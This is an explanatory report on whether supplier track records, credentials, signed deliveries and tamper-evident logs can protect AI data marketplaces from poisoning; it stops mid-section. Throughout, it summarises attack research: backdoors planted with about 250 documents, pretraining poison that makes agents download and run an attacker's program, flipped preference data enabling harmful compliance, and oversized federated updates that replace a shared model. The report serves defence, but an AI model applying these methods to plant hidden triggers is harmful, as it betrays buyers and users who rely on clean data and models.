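# Can verifiable track records keep poisoned data and corrupted models out of shared AI data marketplaces?

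## What shared AI data marketplaces are and why past conduct might protect them

A shared AI data marketplace is a platform or consortium through which several suppliers provide datasets, models or model updates that others use to build AI systems. An operator runs the platform. Some marketplaces sell this material under contract, while others are closed groups of companies or hospitals that pool their work without charging one another. The usual academic definition includes most of these arrangements. *A Survey on Data Markets* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) defines a data market as any mechanism through which buyers and sellers exchange datasets or products derived from them, including trained models, either directly or through an intermediary.

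Buyers in such a market build on material they did not make and often cannot inspect in full, so a hostile supplier can use it to attack their systems. One proposed safeguard is to admit only suppliers whose past good conduct a third party can check. Whether that would work depends partly on what the suppliers deliver.

### Datasets, models and updates

Datasets are the most familiar of these goods, and the trade in them is busy. SimpleClosure, a firm that helps failed startups wind down, opened a platform called Asset Hub in April 2026 to sell the startups' code and workplace records to AI labs. By October it had handled more than 150 deals, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder received roughly $25,000 for a code base and was waiting for perhaps $15,000 more for the company's Slack, Notion, Figma and Google archives. Verb,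 which launched in August 2026, lets consumers sell their own personal data, according to Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026). EBSCO, a library-database company, licenses publishers' journals and e-books for training, as described in its *Power Better AI with High-Impact, Licensed Content*.

Finished models are shared on a much larger scale, though mostly without payment. Hugging Face, a public repository where anyone can upload a model for others to download, listed 3,192,960 models on its *Models* page in late October 2026. Paid licensing also exists, but it is a recent development. In January 2026 the marketing-data company LiveRamp extended its marketplace from advertising audiences to training datasets and ready-made AI models, according to PPC Land's *LiveRamp just turned its data marketplace into an AI model training hub* (2026). *Marketplace for AI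 Models* (Kumar, Finley and colleagues, 2020) compared the commercial marketplaces of the day and found mostly centralized platforms with relatively few models. It also sketched a decentralized market where developers would sell trained models and customers would order custom ones, and it listed poisoned contributions among the problems an operator would have to solve.

A model update is a long list of numbers used to adjust a model, which a participant computes from data that never leaves its own premises. The best-known example of sharing updates is MELLODDY, a consortium in which ten competing pharmaceutical companies trained models on their confidential libraries of chemical compounds. *Benchmarking Robust Aggregation in Gradient Data Marketplaces* (Song, Galhotra and Mehnaz, 2025) describes it alongside a similar project in which four UK hospital groups developed a COVID-19 screening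 test without pooling patient records. Commercial operators now run such networks as a service. Apheris, for example, lists several for drug discovery. In the consortia that the paper describes, members vet one another beforehand and split the costs by agreement, and nobody earns money per update.

A market that pays for each update is still mainly a research design. In the design that Song and colleagues study, a hospital posts a learning task, several clinics submit updates computed on their own records, and a broker selects some of the updates and pays for them. They write that no such marketplace is yet deployed at scale. That is true of their design, in which a buyer sets the task, but the protocol of Bittensor, a blockchain network, has already paid for updates. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) report a live run in which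 strangers on the internet trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and earned tradable tokens according to how useful their updates were. The run's scoring system, Gauntlet, later coordinated the training of a model with 72 billion parameters. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) found this model broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size, though the strongest of those dated from 2023 and 2024.

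Accounts differ on how many people took part. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) gives more than 70 independent contributors, while Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, gives about 20. Contributors could come and go, so both may be right if the lower figure counts only those active at one time. The venture's future is also unsettled. Its developer, Covenant AI, quit Bittensor in April 2026 in a dispute over who really controls the network (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*). The part of the network it left behind has a new name, and a bigger run is planned there.

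### Poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Suppose a bank trains an assistant on transcripts it has bought. A hostile supplier could add transcripts in which the agent gives bad advice about a competitor's product, and the assistant may learn to give similar advice. In model poisoning, the supplier provides a corrupted model or model update and can set its numbers directly, rather than relying on training to produce them.

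Either route can install a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that occurs only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. The bank's assistant might answer every ordinary question properly and reveal account details only after a customer types a certain odd phrase. Backdoors are harder for a marketplace to deal with because they don't affect ordinary performance. A buyer who tests the model on ordinary questions sees a good product, so the supplier gets paid and, in a market that keeps records, gets credit for a clean delivery. Song and colleagues chose backdoors for their experiments because a stealthy attacker can keep collecting rewards while submitting updates that look honest.

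### Why one participant can drag an average

Consortia such as MELLODDY use federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send only model updates. Training proceeds in rounds. A coordinator sends everyone the current model, each participant trains it for a while on private data, and each sends back the resulting change. The coordinator combines the changes, applies the result to the shared model and starts the next round. In the notation of Lidin and colleagues,

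$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \Delta_k,$$

where $\theta$ is the model, $\Delta_k$ is the update from participant $k$, $w_k$ is the weight that update receives and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Giving all $K$ participants the weight $1/K$ makes the sum a plain average.

A single dishonest participant can control a plain average. For example, ten participants might each send a value for one number in the update. Nine are honest, and their values lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and average exactly 1. If the tenth sends −59, the average of all ten is (9 − 59)/10 = −5, and the model moves five times as far as it should, in the opposite direction. The attacker could produce any other average too, because nothing limits the number it sends. Lidin and colleagues warn that even one oversized update could disrupt the whole combination.

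The median, the middle value when all are put in order, by contrast stays between 0.9 and 1.1 in the same example, whatever the tenth participant sends. Half the values lie on either side of the median, so if fewer than half the participants are dishonest, at least one honest value is at or below it and at least one is at or above it. The attacker can therefore shift the result within the range of honest values but not outside it. Rules with this property are called robust aggregation rules.

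This protection works only when dishonest participants are a minority, so a party that can pose as many participants (a Sybil attack) may outvote the honest ones. An update also contains millions or billions of numbers, and an attacker who keeps each of them inside the honest range can still push them all in a direction of its choosing. Song and colleagues tested a standard baseline and 11 widely used combination rules on five real datasets, and found that the rules tended to reject honest suppliers with unusual data as outliers while accepting malicious suppliers who had taken care to resemble one another. A hospital that joined because its patients are unlike everyone else's could therefore have its contributions rejected.

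Gauntlet combines updates in a simpler way than taking their median. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the system rescaled the updates to equal size and then averaged those of the 15 top-scoring participants, giving each a weight of one fifteenth. The 72-billion-parameter run scaled updates relative to their median size. Both methods limit how much a participant can change the model but not the direction of the change, which the system controls by scoring participants.

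### Reputation, records and credentials

A safeguard built on past conduct has to distinguish between trust, trustworthiness and reputation, which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. Wu and Konstantinidis (2025), in *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing*, define trust as one party's subjective belief about how likely another is to act as expected, even when nobody is watching. Trustworthiness is the quality that would justify that belief. Reputation is a community's shared perception of that quality, built from ratings, reviews and referrals. A buyer wants a trustworthy supplier but can observe only reputation. A supplier planning its first attack is untrustworthy but has the reputation of an honest one, and polling its past customers won't reveal the difference.

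Reputation is built from a track record, the history of a supplier's past deliveries and how others judged them. A credential instead establishes who someone is, through a signed statement by an issuer that others can check, for example that a clinic holds a medical licence. A system can rely on one without the other. MELLODDY admitted ten known companies because of who they were, before they had sent any updates. Gauntlet lets anyone register without approval or identification and judges them on performance. In each round a validator, the program that scores submissions, takes a sample of participants and measures how much each one's update reduces the model's error on a small batch of text. It ranks them, uses the ranking to adjust a rating that carries over from round to round, and lets only the top scorers' updates into the model. Each basic failure, such as a late or malformed submission,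 multiplies part of the participant's score by 0.75, so five in a row would by themselves cut that part to about 24 percent of what it was.

Gauntlet therefore already has an admission rule based on a track record, and the rule works without identifying the participants. But it is mainly meant to reward useful work and keep out idlers, and it is harder to use a track record to keep out a patient saboteur.

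### The argument for relying on past conduct

The case for using track records as a security measure rests on four premises:

1. Past conduct predicts future conduct.
2. The prospect of losing access deters attack.
3. A banned party cannot return under a new name or borrow another's record.
4. Someone detects misconduct and enters it in the record.

The premises about prediction and deterrence describe separate ways a track record could help. If suppliers' conduct is stable, the operator can use their records to identify the good ones and keep them. If suppliers fear exclusion, even one with bad intentions will deliver clean data as long as the market is worth more to it than the attack. Either effect might be enough alone, but both depend on detecting misconduct and on bans that suppliers can't evade, so the failure of either of those premises undermines the whole scheme. Later sections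 test all four premises, and there are reasons to doubt each.

Past conduct best predicts faults that a supplier cannot help, such as sloppy labeling, because these tend to recur. A supplier can decide to attack for the first time at any point. Deterrence has better support in the literature. Wu and Konstantinidis describe reputation as a form of social control that discourages malicious acts and is slow to build and quick to lose. But it can only discourage a supplier that expects to sell again. The startups on Asset Hub are closing down and each sells its archive once, so they have no record of earlier deliveries and no future sales to lose. The only party to the transaction with a lasting record is the broker, SimpleClosure, which did not create the data. An operator could hold the broker accountable for its sellers, but would then have to trust the broker's own checks.

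When a marketplace operator bans a supplier, the ban applies only to the name that supplier used, so the same party may return under a new one. In the running example in Song and colleagues' paper, two clinics are really one party using two identities to collect payment twice, and the broker does not know it. Credentials can make new identities harder to obtain, but they also make the marketplace somewhat less open.

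The premise about detection may be the weakest. Gauntlet's validator checks whether an update lowers the model's error on ordinary text, and a backdoored update can do that too. Lidin and colleagues list malicious behavior that the scoring doesn't detect as a remaining risk in their system. When that happens, bad deliveries earn good marks, and the record misleads buyers more than having no record would.

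Suppose a buyer assembles 1,000,000 training documents, 10,000 from each of 100 suppliers. One supplier has made 50 clean deliveries and plans to poison the next. It made those deliveries under its own name, buyers correctly judged them to be good, and it has never been banned, so any admission rule that looks only at past conduct will rank it among the safest suppliers in the market. It controls 1 percent of the buyer's documents. Whether that share is negligible or far more than an attacker needs depends on how many poisoned documents it takes to corrupt a model.

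## How much poison an attacker needs to deliver

The supplier with 50 clean deliveries controls 1 percent of the buyer's documents. If corrupting a model took 10 percent, ten suppliers of that size would have to turn dishonest together, so an operator could admit an occasional bad one without the model being corrupted. But if part of one delivery is enough, every supplier the operator admits has to be honest in every delivery.

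A track record has to guarantee far more when one delivery is enough. Suppose each of the 100 suppliers has, independently of the others, a 1 percent chance of poisoning its next delivery. The chance that ten or more of them do so is less than one in a million, but the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 0.63.$$

To cut that 63 percent to 1 percent, the operator would need suppliers who each poison about one delivery in 10,000, and 50 clean deliveries are far too few to show a rate that low.

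### What the attacker wants

How much poison an attacker needs depends first on the attacker's aim. *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks on federated learning (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), separates untargeted attacks, which make a model worse in general, from targeted ones, which make it misbehave on chosen inputs. A marketplace that pays its suppliers also attracts people who only want the money.

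Someone selling worthless data might pad a delivery with filler or sell the same records twice. They don't need to deliver a minimum amount of bad data, because they are paid for every worthless document that gets accepted. They also don't need the model to fail, and they want to keep selling, so the threat of exclusion deters them somewhat.

A saboteur, such as a rival inside a consortium, wants the model to perform badly, and that takes bulk. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in the share $\varepsilon$ of corrupted training text. They compared the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and found that the relative increase roughly followed a power law:

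$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}.$$

They also proved that if the training objective changes smoothly with $\varepsilon$, the exponent $a$ should generally be 2. The poison shifts the model's parameters by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, but the clean model already minimizes the loss, so a small shift raises the loss only in proportion to the shift's square. The measured exponents were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, which they attribute to rare examples that carry much of the useful signal. With an exponent of 2, a supplier holding 1 percent of the corpus would do a hundredth of the damage of a group holding 10 percent, compared with a tenth if the exponent were 1. A lone supplier can therefore do fairly little damage to a model trained on a large dataset, and that damage shows up on ordinary tests.

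An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to pass those tests. The reward comes after deployment, for instance when the bank's assistant reveals account details, and may be worth more than all the attacker's future sales. The attack needs to succeed only once and can require very little poison.

### About 250 documents

Researchers used to assume that this attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1 percent. Larger models train on more text, so the attacker would need more poisoned data as models grew, and the amount would soon become impractical. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in what were then the largest experiments of their kind.

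They worked mainly on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that number of tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

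The attack trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger word. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. If the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents failed at every size. For the largest model, 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of its training data. The attack worked even though this model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest models. One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution.

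The team found the same pattern with a different behavior when they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task, needed even fewer. Here the team taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Their fitted curve for the success rate is

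$$\text{success} = 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, enlarging the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples means that the attacker needs only about 3.4 more poisoned ones for the same success rate, since $\ln(5/3)/(-\ln 0.86)\approx 3.4$. Other formulas could fit the same points, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the direct measurements agree. When the team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples achieved more than 80 percent success across the same hundredfold range.

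Gibberish is a nuisance, and it is among the easiest behaviors to implant. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors. The team also didn't put its 72 models through the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Smaller trials suggested that such training can remove a backdoor. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 corrective examples cut the success rate to below 30 percent, and similar training brought Pythia's close to zero. However, those examples taught the models to answer German questions in English, which is nearly the exact opposite of the implanted behavior, and a buyer usually doesn't know which behavior to train against.

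### A harmful backdoor that survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harmful behavior. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. An attack succeeded if the agent issued a command to download and run the attacker's program. The trigger was either a rare string of characters or an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name.

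The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries. The document counts for the 0.1 percent runs are calculated from the average length of the poisoned documents.

| Model size (parameters) | Trigger | Poisoned documents | Share of training text | Success | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | File path | 250 | 0.00005% | 0% | 1 |
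| 4 billion | File path | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 92.7% | 3 |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 1 |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 1 |
| 4 billion | Rare string | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% | 3 |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0% | 1 |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 1 |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 4.0% | 3 |

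In the most successful setting, the agent issued the command on about half of individual tries. It never did so on a standard set of clean prompts, and its scores on ordinary benchmarks matched those of an unpoisoned model.

So 250 documents were not enough for this attack. The comparison with Souly and colleagues is a little unfair, because the documents here averaged about 200 tokens and theirs averaged 1,680. The 2,500-document runs are closer in total tokens, but the attack had almost no effect in those either. The results are also noisy. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the attack worked better with 50,000 documents than with 500,000, though the smaller dose's share of the training data was a quarter of the larger one's, rather than a tenth, because that run used a smaller corpus. Single runs can't show exactly what dose this attack needs, or whether its success depends on the number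 of poisoned documents or their share of the data.

Earlier evidence was also mixed on whether poison survives later training. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites experiments in which it did when it made up between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. Souly and colleagues note that in previous work of this kind, backdoors that switch off a model's safety rules mostly did not persist.

### One bad delivery after 50 good ones

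In the running example, 250 documents are 2.5 percent of the 10,000 in the supplier's 51st delivery and 0.025 percent of the buyer's million. The supplier can therefore fill the rest of the delivery with 9,750 good documents and still carry out the gibberish attack.

That conclusion depends on how the buyer uses the data. A million documents of ordinary length come to one or two billion tokens, less than the 6 billion in the smallest run by Souly and colleagues. A buyer who is pretraining a model would add much more text from elsewhere, but their results suggest that this wouldn't weaken the attack. The backdoor would still have to survive any later training. A buyer who is fine-tuning has more reason to worry, since 250 is several times the number of poisoned examples that worked in their fine-tuning tests. The largest fine-tuning set they tried had 100,000 examples, but by their fitted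 curve, a set of a million would require only about one more poisoned example.

The order and intensity of training also affect how much poison an attacker needs. Poison worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning. When it all came at the start, the clean examples that followed mostly erased its effect, so a buyer who finishes training on data from a trusted source gains some protection. With a gentler training setting, an attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 90 poisoned examples instead of 20.

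In our example, the amount of poison needed for the harmful agent backdoor depends on whether the attack requires a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the corpus. If it requires half a million documents regardless of corpus size, the supplier would have to fill 50 whole deliveries with poison, giving the operator 50 chances to notice. If it requires 0.1 percent of the corpus, the supplier would need only 1,000 poisoned documents, a tenth of one delivery. Hu and colleagues tested the 0.1 percent dose on only one corpus size, so their results are consistent with either possibility.

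An admitted supplier also avoids the hardest part of the attack, which is getting poisoned material into a training set. Anthropic argues that this already limited attackers more than the number of documents did. Someone who posts poison on the open web can't be sure that a developer will collect it or that it will pass the developer's filters, whereas a marketplace supplier has a contract with a buyer who intends to use what it delivers. Attacks through the open web can still be practical. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for estimating how much poison gets through and concludes that public comment sections are a feasible route. A survey, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned images,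 at only about $60.

### Flipped answers and preference data

A supplier can also poison a dataset by changing its answers. For example, they could label a stop sign as a speed limit sign in a set of images, or replace a refusal with a harmful reply in data for an assistant. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced 90 of the 4,500 refusals in a fine-tuning set (2 percent) with harmful replies and added an innocent-sounding trigger sentence to each of the 90 questions. The resulting model complied with more than 90 percent of harmful requests that contained the sentence.

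Most developers then train the model further on preference data, which consists of pairs of answers that human raters have ranked. Clean preference data disabled this backdoor almost completely, but a dishonest rating firm can plant its own backdoor by reversing the ranking wherever the trigger appears. How much it must reverse depends on the training method. With direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on the pairs themselves, reversing 1.5 percent of the pairs gave the attack a 92.8 percent success rate in a small model, and reversing 2 percent gave it a 100 percent success rate. The older method trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the assistant to score well. With this method, reversing even 5 percent of the pairs achieved almost nothing by itself.

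If 100 firms supplied equal numbers of pairs, one firm that reversed all of its pairs would poison only 1 percent of the data. Sanderson and colleagues found that 1 percent was enough for complete success when someone had also poisoned 0.5 percent of the earlier refusals, about 22 examples, with the same trigger. The older method was also vulnerable to this combination, at least in larger models. One party could carry out the attack by selling fine-tuning examples under one name and ratings under another, and a test of either delivery alone might find no working backdoor. The experiments varied the poisoned percentage within a dataset of fixed size, so they don't show whether a larger pool of ratings would dilute the attack.

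Some buyers keep the documents they purchase in a library that their model searches when it answers a question, instead of training on them. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an attack on such systems that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time with five planted documents per target question.

### When one file is the whole attack

In federated learning, a single update can replace the shared model. Suppose the coordinator takes a plain average of $K$ updates and applies it with step size $\alpha$, and an attacker wants the shared model $\theta_{t-1}$ to become a backdoored model $\theta^{*}$. Late in training the honest updates are small, so the attacker can ignore them and send

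$$\Delta = \frac{K}{\alpha}\,(\theta_{t-1}-\theta^{*}).$$

Averaging divides the attacker's update by $K$, the step multiplies it by $\alpha$, and the shared model ends up close to $\theta^{*}$. With ten participants and a step size of 1, the attacker only has to make its update ten times larger than the change it wants. Zhang and colleagues describe a version that also trains the backdoored model to look ordinary to anomaly detectors. Rescaling all updates to equal size, as Gauntlet did, blocks the enlargement. The attacker then has to shift the model over many rounds, which gives its track record time to affect the outcome.

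A supplier who uploads a finished model faces no such limit, because it poisoned the model in private with as much data as it liked. *RAGLeak* (2026), which studies backdoors that leak private data from systems that search a document library, used a default poisoning rate of 40 percent, which no supplier with 1 percent of a shared dataset could reach. At 40 percent, the attack succeeded about 90 percent of the time on a healthcare dataset. Higher rates added little and made the system less useful.

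Private training also makes more complicated behavior possible. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) needed fewer than 1,000 examples to give a model a simple fixed-trigger backdoor, but about 60,000 to make it covertly favor a particular politician in certain situations. Those 60,000 examples would fill six of our supplier's deliveries, whereas someone who uploads the finished model delivers one file. An operator can limit how many documents a newcomer sells, but has no equivalent limit for models.

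## Making a supplier's identity and history verifiable

If an operator wants to trust a supplier with 50 clean deliveries more than it trusts a newcomer, it needs evidence that one party made all 50, that nobody has since altered the files or the verdicts, and that the list has no gaps. The supplier benefits from a good record, so its own word is not enough, and buyers may not want to rely on the operator's word either. Signatures and logs can provide most of this evidence in a form that outsiders can check. An issuer first establishes who the supplier is and signs a credential. The supplier then signs a fingerprint of each delivery, and the operator records the delivery and the later verdict on it in a log that nobody can alter without detection. Before training, the buyer checks the signatures and the log.

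These checks don't test for poison, so the supplier in the running example, who hides 250 poisoned documents in its 51st delivery, would pass all of them. They still matter because an operator can hold a record against a supplier only if the supplier can't disown it.

### The issuer signs a credential

The supplier signs files with a private digital key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check those signatures with the matching public key. But anyone can also make a new pair of keys in a moment, so a key doesn't show who holds it. An issuer can make that link by signing a credential, which is a statement that a certain key belongs to a certain supplier. A medical licensing board, for example, can check a clinic's papers and sign a credential stating that the key belongs to a licensed clinic. The credential can be very short. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic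 Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) describes a system built for hospital consortia in which a credential contains only the hospital's address on a shared ledger, the time of issue and an expiry date.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, has a standard format for such statements, called verifiable credentials. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.1* (2026) likens them to driver's licences and university degrees that a machine can check. Version 2.0 of the format became a full standard in May 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Verifiable Credentials 2.0 now a W3C standard*. A credential also needs a name for the supplier. For this, W3C offers decentralized identifiers, which need no central registrar and belong to whoever holds the matching private key. Software looks up an identifier to find its public keys. Version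 1.0 of the identifiers has been a standard since 2022. In March 2026, W3C asked developers to try out version 1.1, as PPC Land's *W3C pushes DIDs v1.1 to implementations* (2026) reported. By August, it was also asking them to try out the rules for looking up identifiers, according to PPC Land's *W3C sets September 3 deadline for feedback on DID Resolution v1* (2026).

A valid credential proves that the issuer vouched for the holder of a key, but not that the issuer checked carefully or that the original holder still controls the key, since suppliers can lose or sell their identities. Hospitals are also much easier to vouch for than people who sell chat transcripts, because public authorities license hospitals and nobody licenses transcript sellers. A general data marketplace might therefore have to act as its own issuer and decide what counts as proof of identity.

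A data space is a network in which organizations exchange data under common rules, through gateway software called a connector. European data spaces tie participation to legal entities. *Autonomous AI agents acting safely within governed data-sharing environments* (Turkmayali, 2026) describes a proposal from the International Data Spaces Association to extend this arrangement to AI agents that find and negotiate for data on a company's behalf. Before a transaction, the connector would verify a credential naming the company, the agent's current session, the model behind the agent, the tools it may use, its purpose and its assurance level. If the agent handed work to a second agent, the same limits and the company's liability would carry over, so a company that ran a thousand agents would still be one participant.

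The assurance level is the closest thing in this credential to a track record, though it is based on test certificates and accreditations, not past deliveries. The proposal is also unfinished. The protocol for exchanges between connectors is a draft international standard (ISO/IEC DIS 26450), but there is no agreed specification yet for how a company declares that an agent acts for it.

### The supplier signs each delivery

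Signing a large dataset directly would be slow, so the supplier signs its hash, a short string that software computes from the file. The common SHA-256 function produces a 64-character hash for a file of any size. Changing a single letter in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The buyer computes the hash of the received file and checks the supplier's signature against it. If the signature is valid, the holder of the supplier's key signed this exact file.

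In some cases this is enough to stop poisoning. Several public image datasets are lists of links, and an attacker can buy a lapsed web domain and replace the pictures there. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA, the FBI and other US, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies, estimates that an attacker could buy enough control of a dataset for roughly $1,000 in many cases. If the curators publish a hash of each picture alongside its link, a downloader can discard every picture that has changed. This works because an honest party recorded the hashes before the attacker replaced the pictures. A supplier who is the attacker can poison the data before signing it, and the signature then shows only that the data hasn't changed since.

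Finished models now have their own signing standard. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used it since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalog. According to OpenSSF, Google and Kaggle, a data-science site Google owns, have also worked on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. But a signature made during upload can't verify anything that happened to the model earlier. OpenSSF notes that users of public model hubs have no indication that an uploaded model matches what its makers intended during training.

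Publishers using the standard can sign with their own keys or with Sigstore, a free signing service. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes how a publisher logs in to Sigstore with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, signs the file, and has the signature recorded in a public log. This leaves the publisher with no long-lived key that could be stolen. *Sentry* (2025) adapts Sigstore's format to datasets as well as models. An account on an identity service is useful evidence, but weaker than a licence. A marketplace that accepts any account can tell, for example, that the same account signed 50 deliveries, but not who is behind it.

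Publishers also have to sign everything that affects a model's behavior. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and settings files that accompany a model. Publishers often leave these files out when they sign the weights (the model's parameters). Signing the whole release and checking it whenever the model runs would block the attack, but according to the paper, publishers on open hubs rarely do so because they expect users to edit these files.

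### When buyers run a different file

People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. A third party often makes this version, so the developer's signature doesn't cover it. The third party can sign its own file, but its signature wouldn't show whether the file has a backdoor. If buyers later find one, the marketplace operator may not know whether to record it against the developer or the third party.

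One solution is to repeat the compression from the signed original and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether outsiders could do this for the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. Two contained no model file. Of the other 198, 148 had sources that a third party could retrieve, but none recorded the full software environment used for the compression, and GGUF has no field for it. The environment matters because compilers and processors round numbers differently, and a tiny difference can change the stored weights.

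The researchers were able to recover the missing information in most of the cases they tried. They took four repositories that disclosed more than usual and repeated the compression using the published details, but this reproduced none of the files in a common 4-bit format. After they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and in some cases the number of bits used for each part of the model, seven of eight target files matched exactly on one family of processors and five on another. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on every platform they tested and raised perplexity by only 0.06 percent. Exact rebuilding can work at scale for conventional software, as more than 96 percent of the packages in Debian, a version of Linux, now rebuild to the same bytes in its continuous tests.

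Without an exact match, a buyer has to decide whether the differences are normal variation or tampering. In Liu and Tsai's tests, an attacker could alter up to about 0.2 percent of the weights at random without exceeding the normal variation, and their statistical test failed to detect a targeted edit. An exact match proves that the model was compressed without tampering, but if the original model has a backdoor, the compressed copy has it too.

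### Where the ingredients came from

A buyer who wants to know what went into a delivery, as well as who signed it, can check a provenance manifest, which is a signed list of a file's sources. C2PA, a coalition best known for labels that show how a photo was made and edited, extends these manifests to AI in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*. The manifest for a dataset holds a hash of each part, and the one for a fine-tuned model names the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. If a developer also signs intermediate versions during training, others can trace each version to the one before it and the data that changed it. The guidance also suggests recording how the developer divided the data into batches, because an attacker could tamper with the order of training. The position of the poisoned data did affect the fine-tuning attacks by Souly and colleagues.

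C2PA manifests reveal only tampering that happens after someone signs the data. C2PA therefore overstates the protection when it suggests that a model trained on data and software with manifests can make secure predictions. That is true only if the signers were honest and hadn't accepted poisoned data from someone else.

A bill of materials is a broader ingredient list that also covers software and infrastructure. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) set out what one should contain for an AI system. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from France's cybersecurity agency, announced the document in May. The list should include hashes of models and datasets, the organizations that contributed data, how they collected and labeled it, and a signature by whoever compiled the list. All of this is voluntary. The party compiling it may not be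 the producer, and should enter "unknown" for a model hash or version they can't obtain. The working group writes that a bill of materials isn't sufficient to secure a supply chain. For ordinary software, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) updates a US baseline from 2021.

These lists are most useful after something goes wrong. If an operator learns that a supplier poisoned a dataset, buyers can search their bills of materials for its hash and find every model trained on it. This works only if the lists are trustworthy. C2PA points out that files in SPDX 2.3, a widely used format, are unsigned, so an attacker can change the hashes inside them.

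Ingredient lists don't show how a product was made. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that they omit which working session introduced a change and whether a person reviewed it. Two other schemes cover parts of the process. With in-toto, each party in a supply chain signs a record of the step it performed, and SLSA sets rules for recording where and from what source software was built. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that neither Sigstore nor SLSA records which marketplace distributed a file. A marketplace operator would have to add that record to show whether a bad file came through its platform.

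### The log keeps the history in order

Signatures on individual deliveries don't show a supplier's whole history. If a supplier kept its own collection of signed verdicts, it could show buyers the 50 good ones and leave out three bad ones. An operator can prevent this by logging every delivery on arrival, before anyone assesses it, so that buyers can see when a delivery has no verdict.

The log must also resist later editing. The simplest method includes the previous entry's hash in each new one:

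$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

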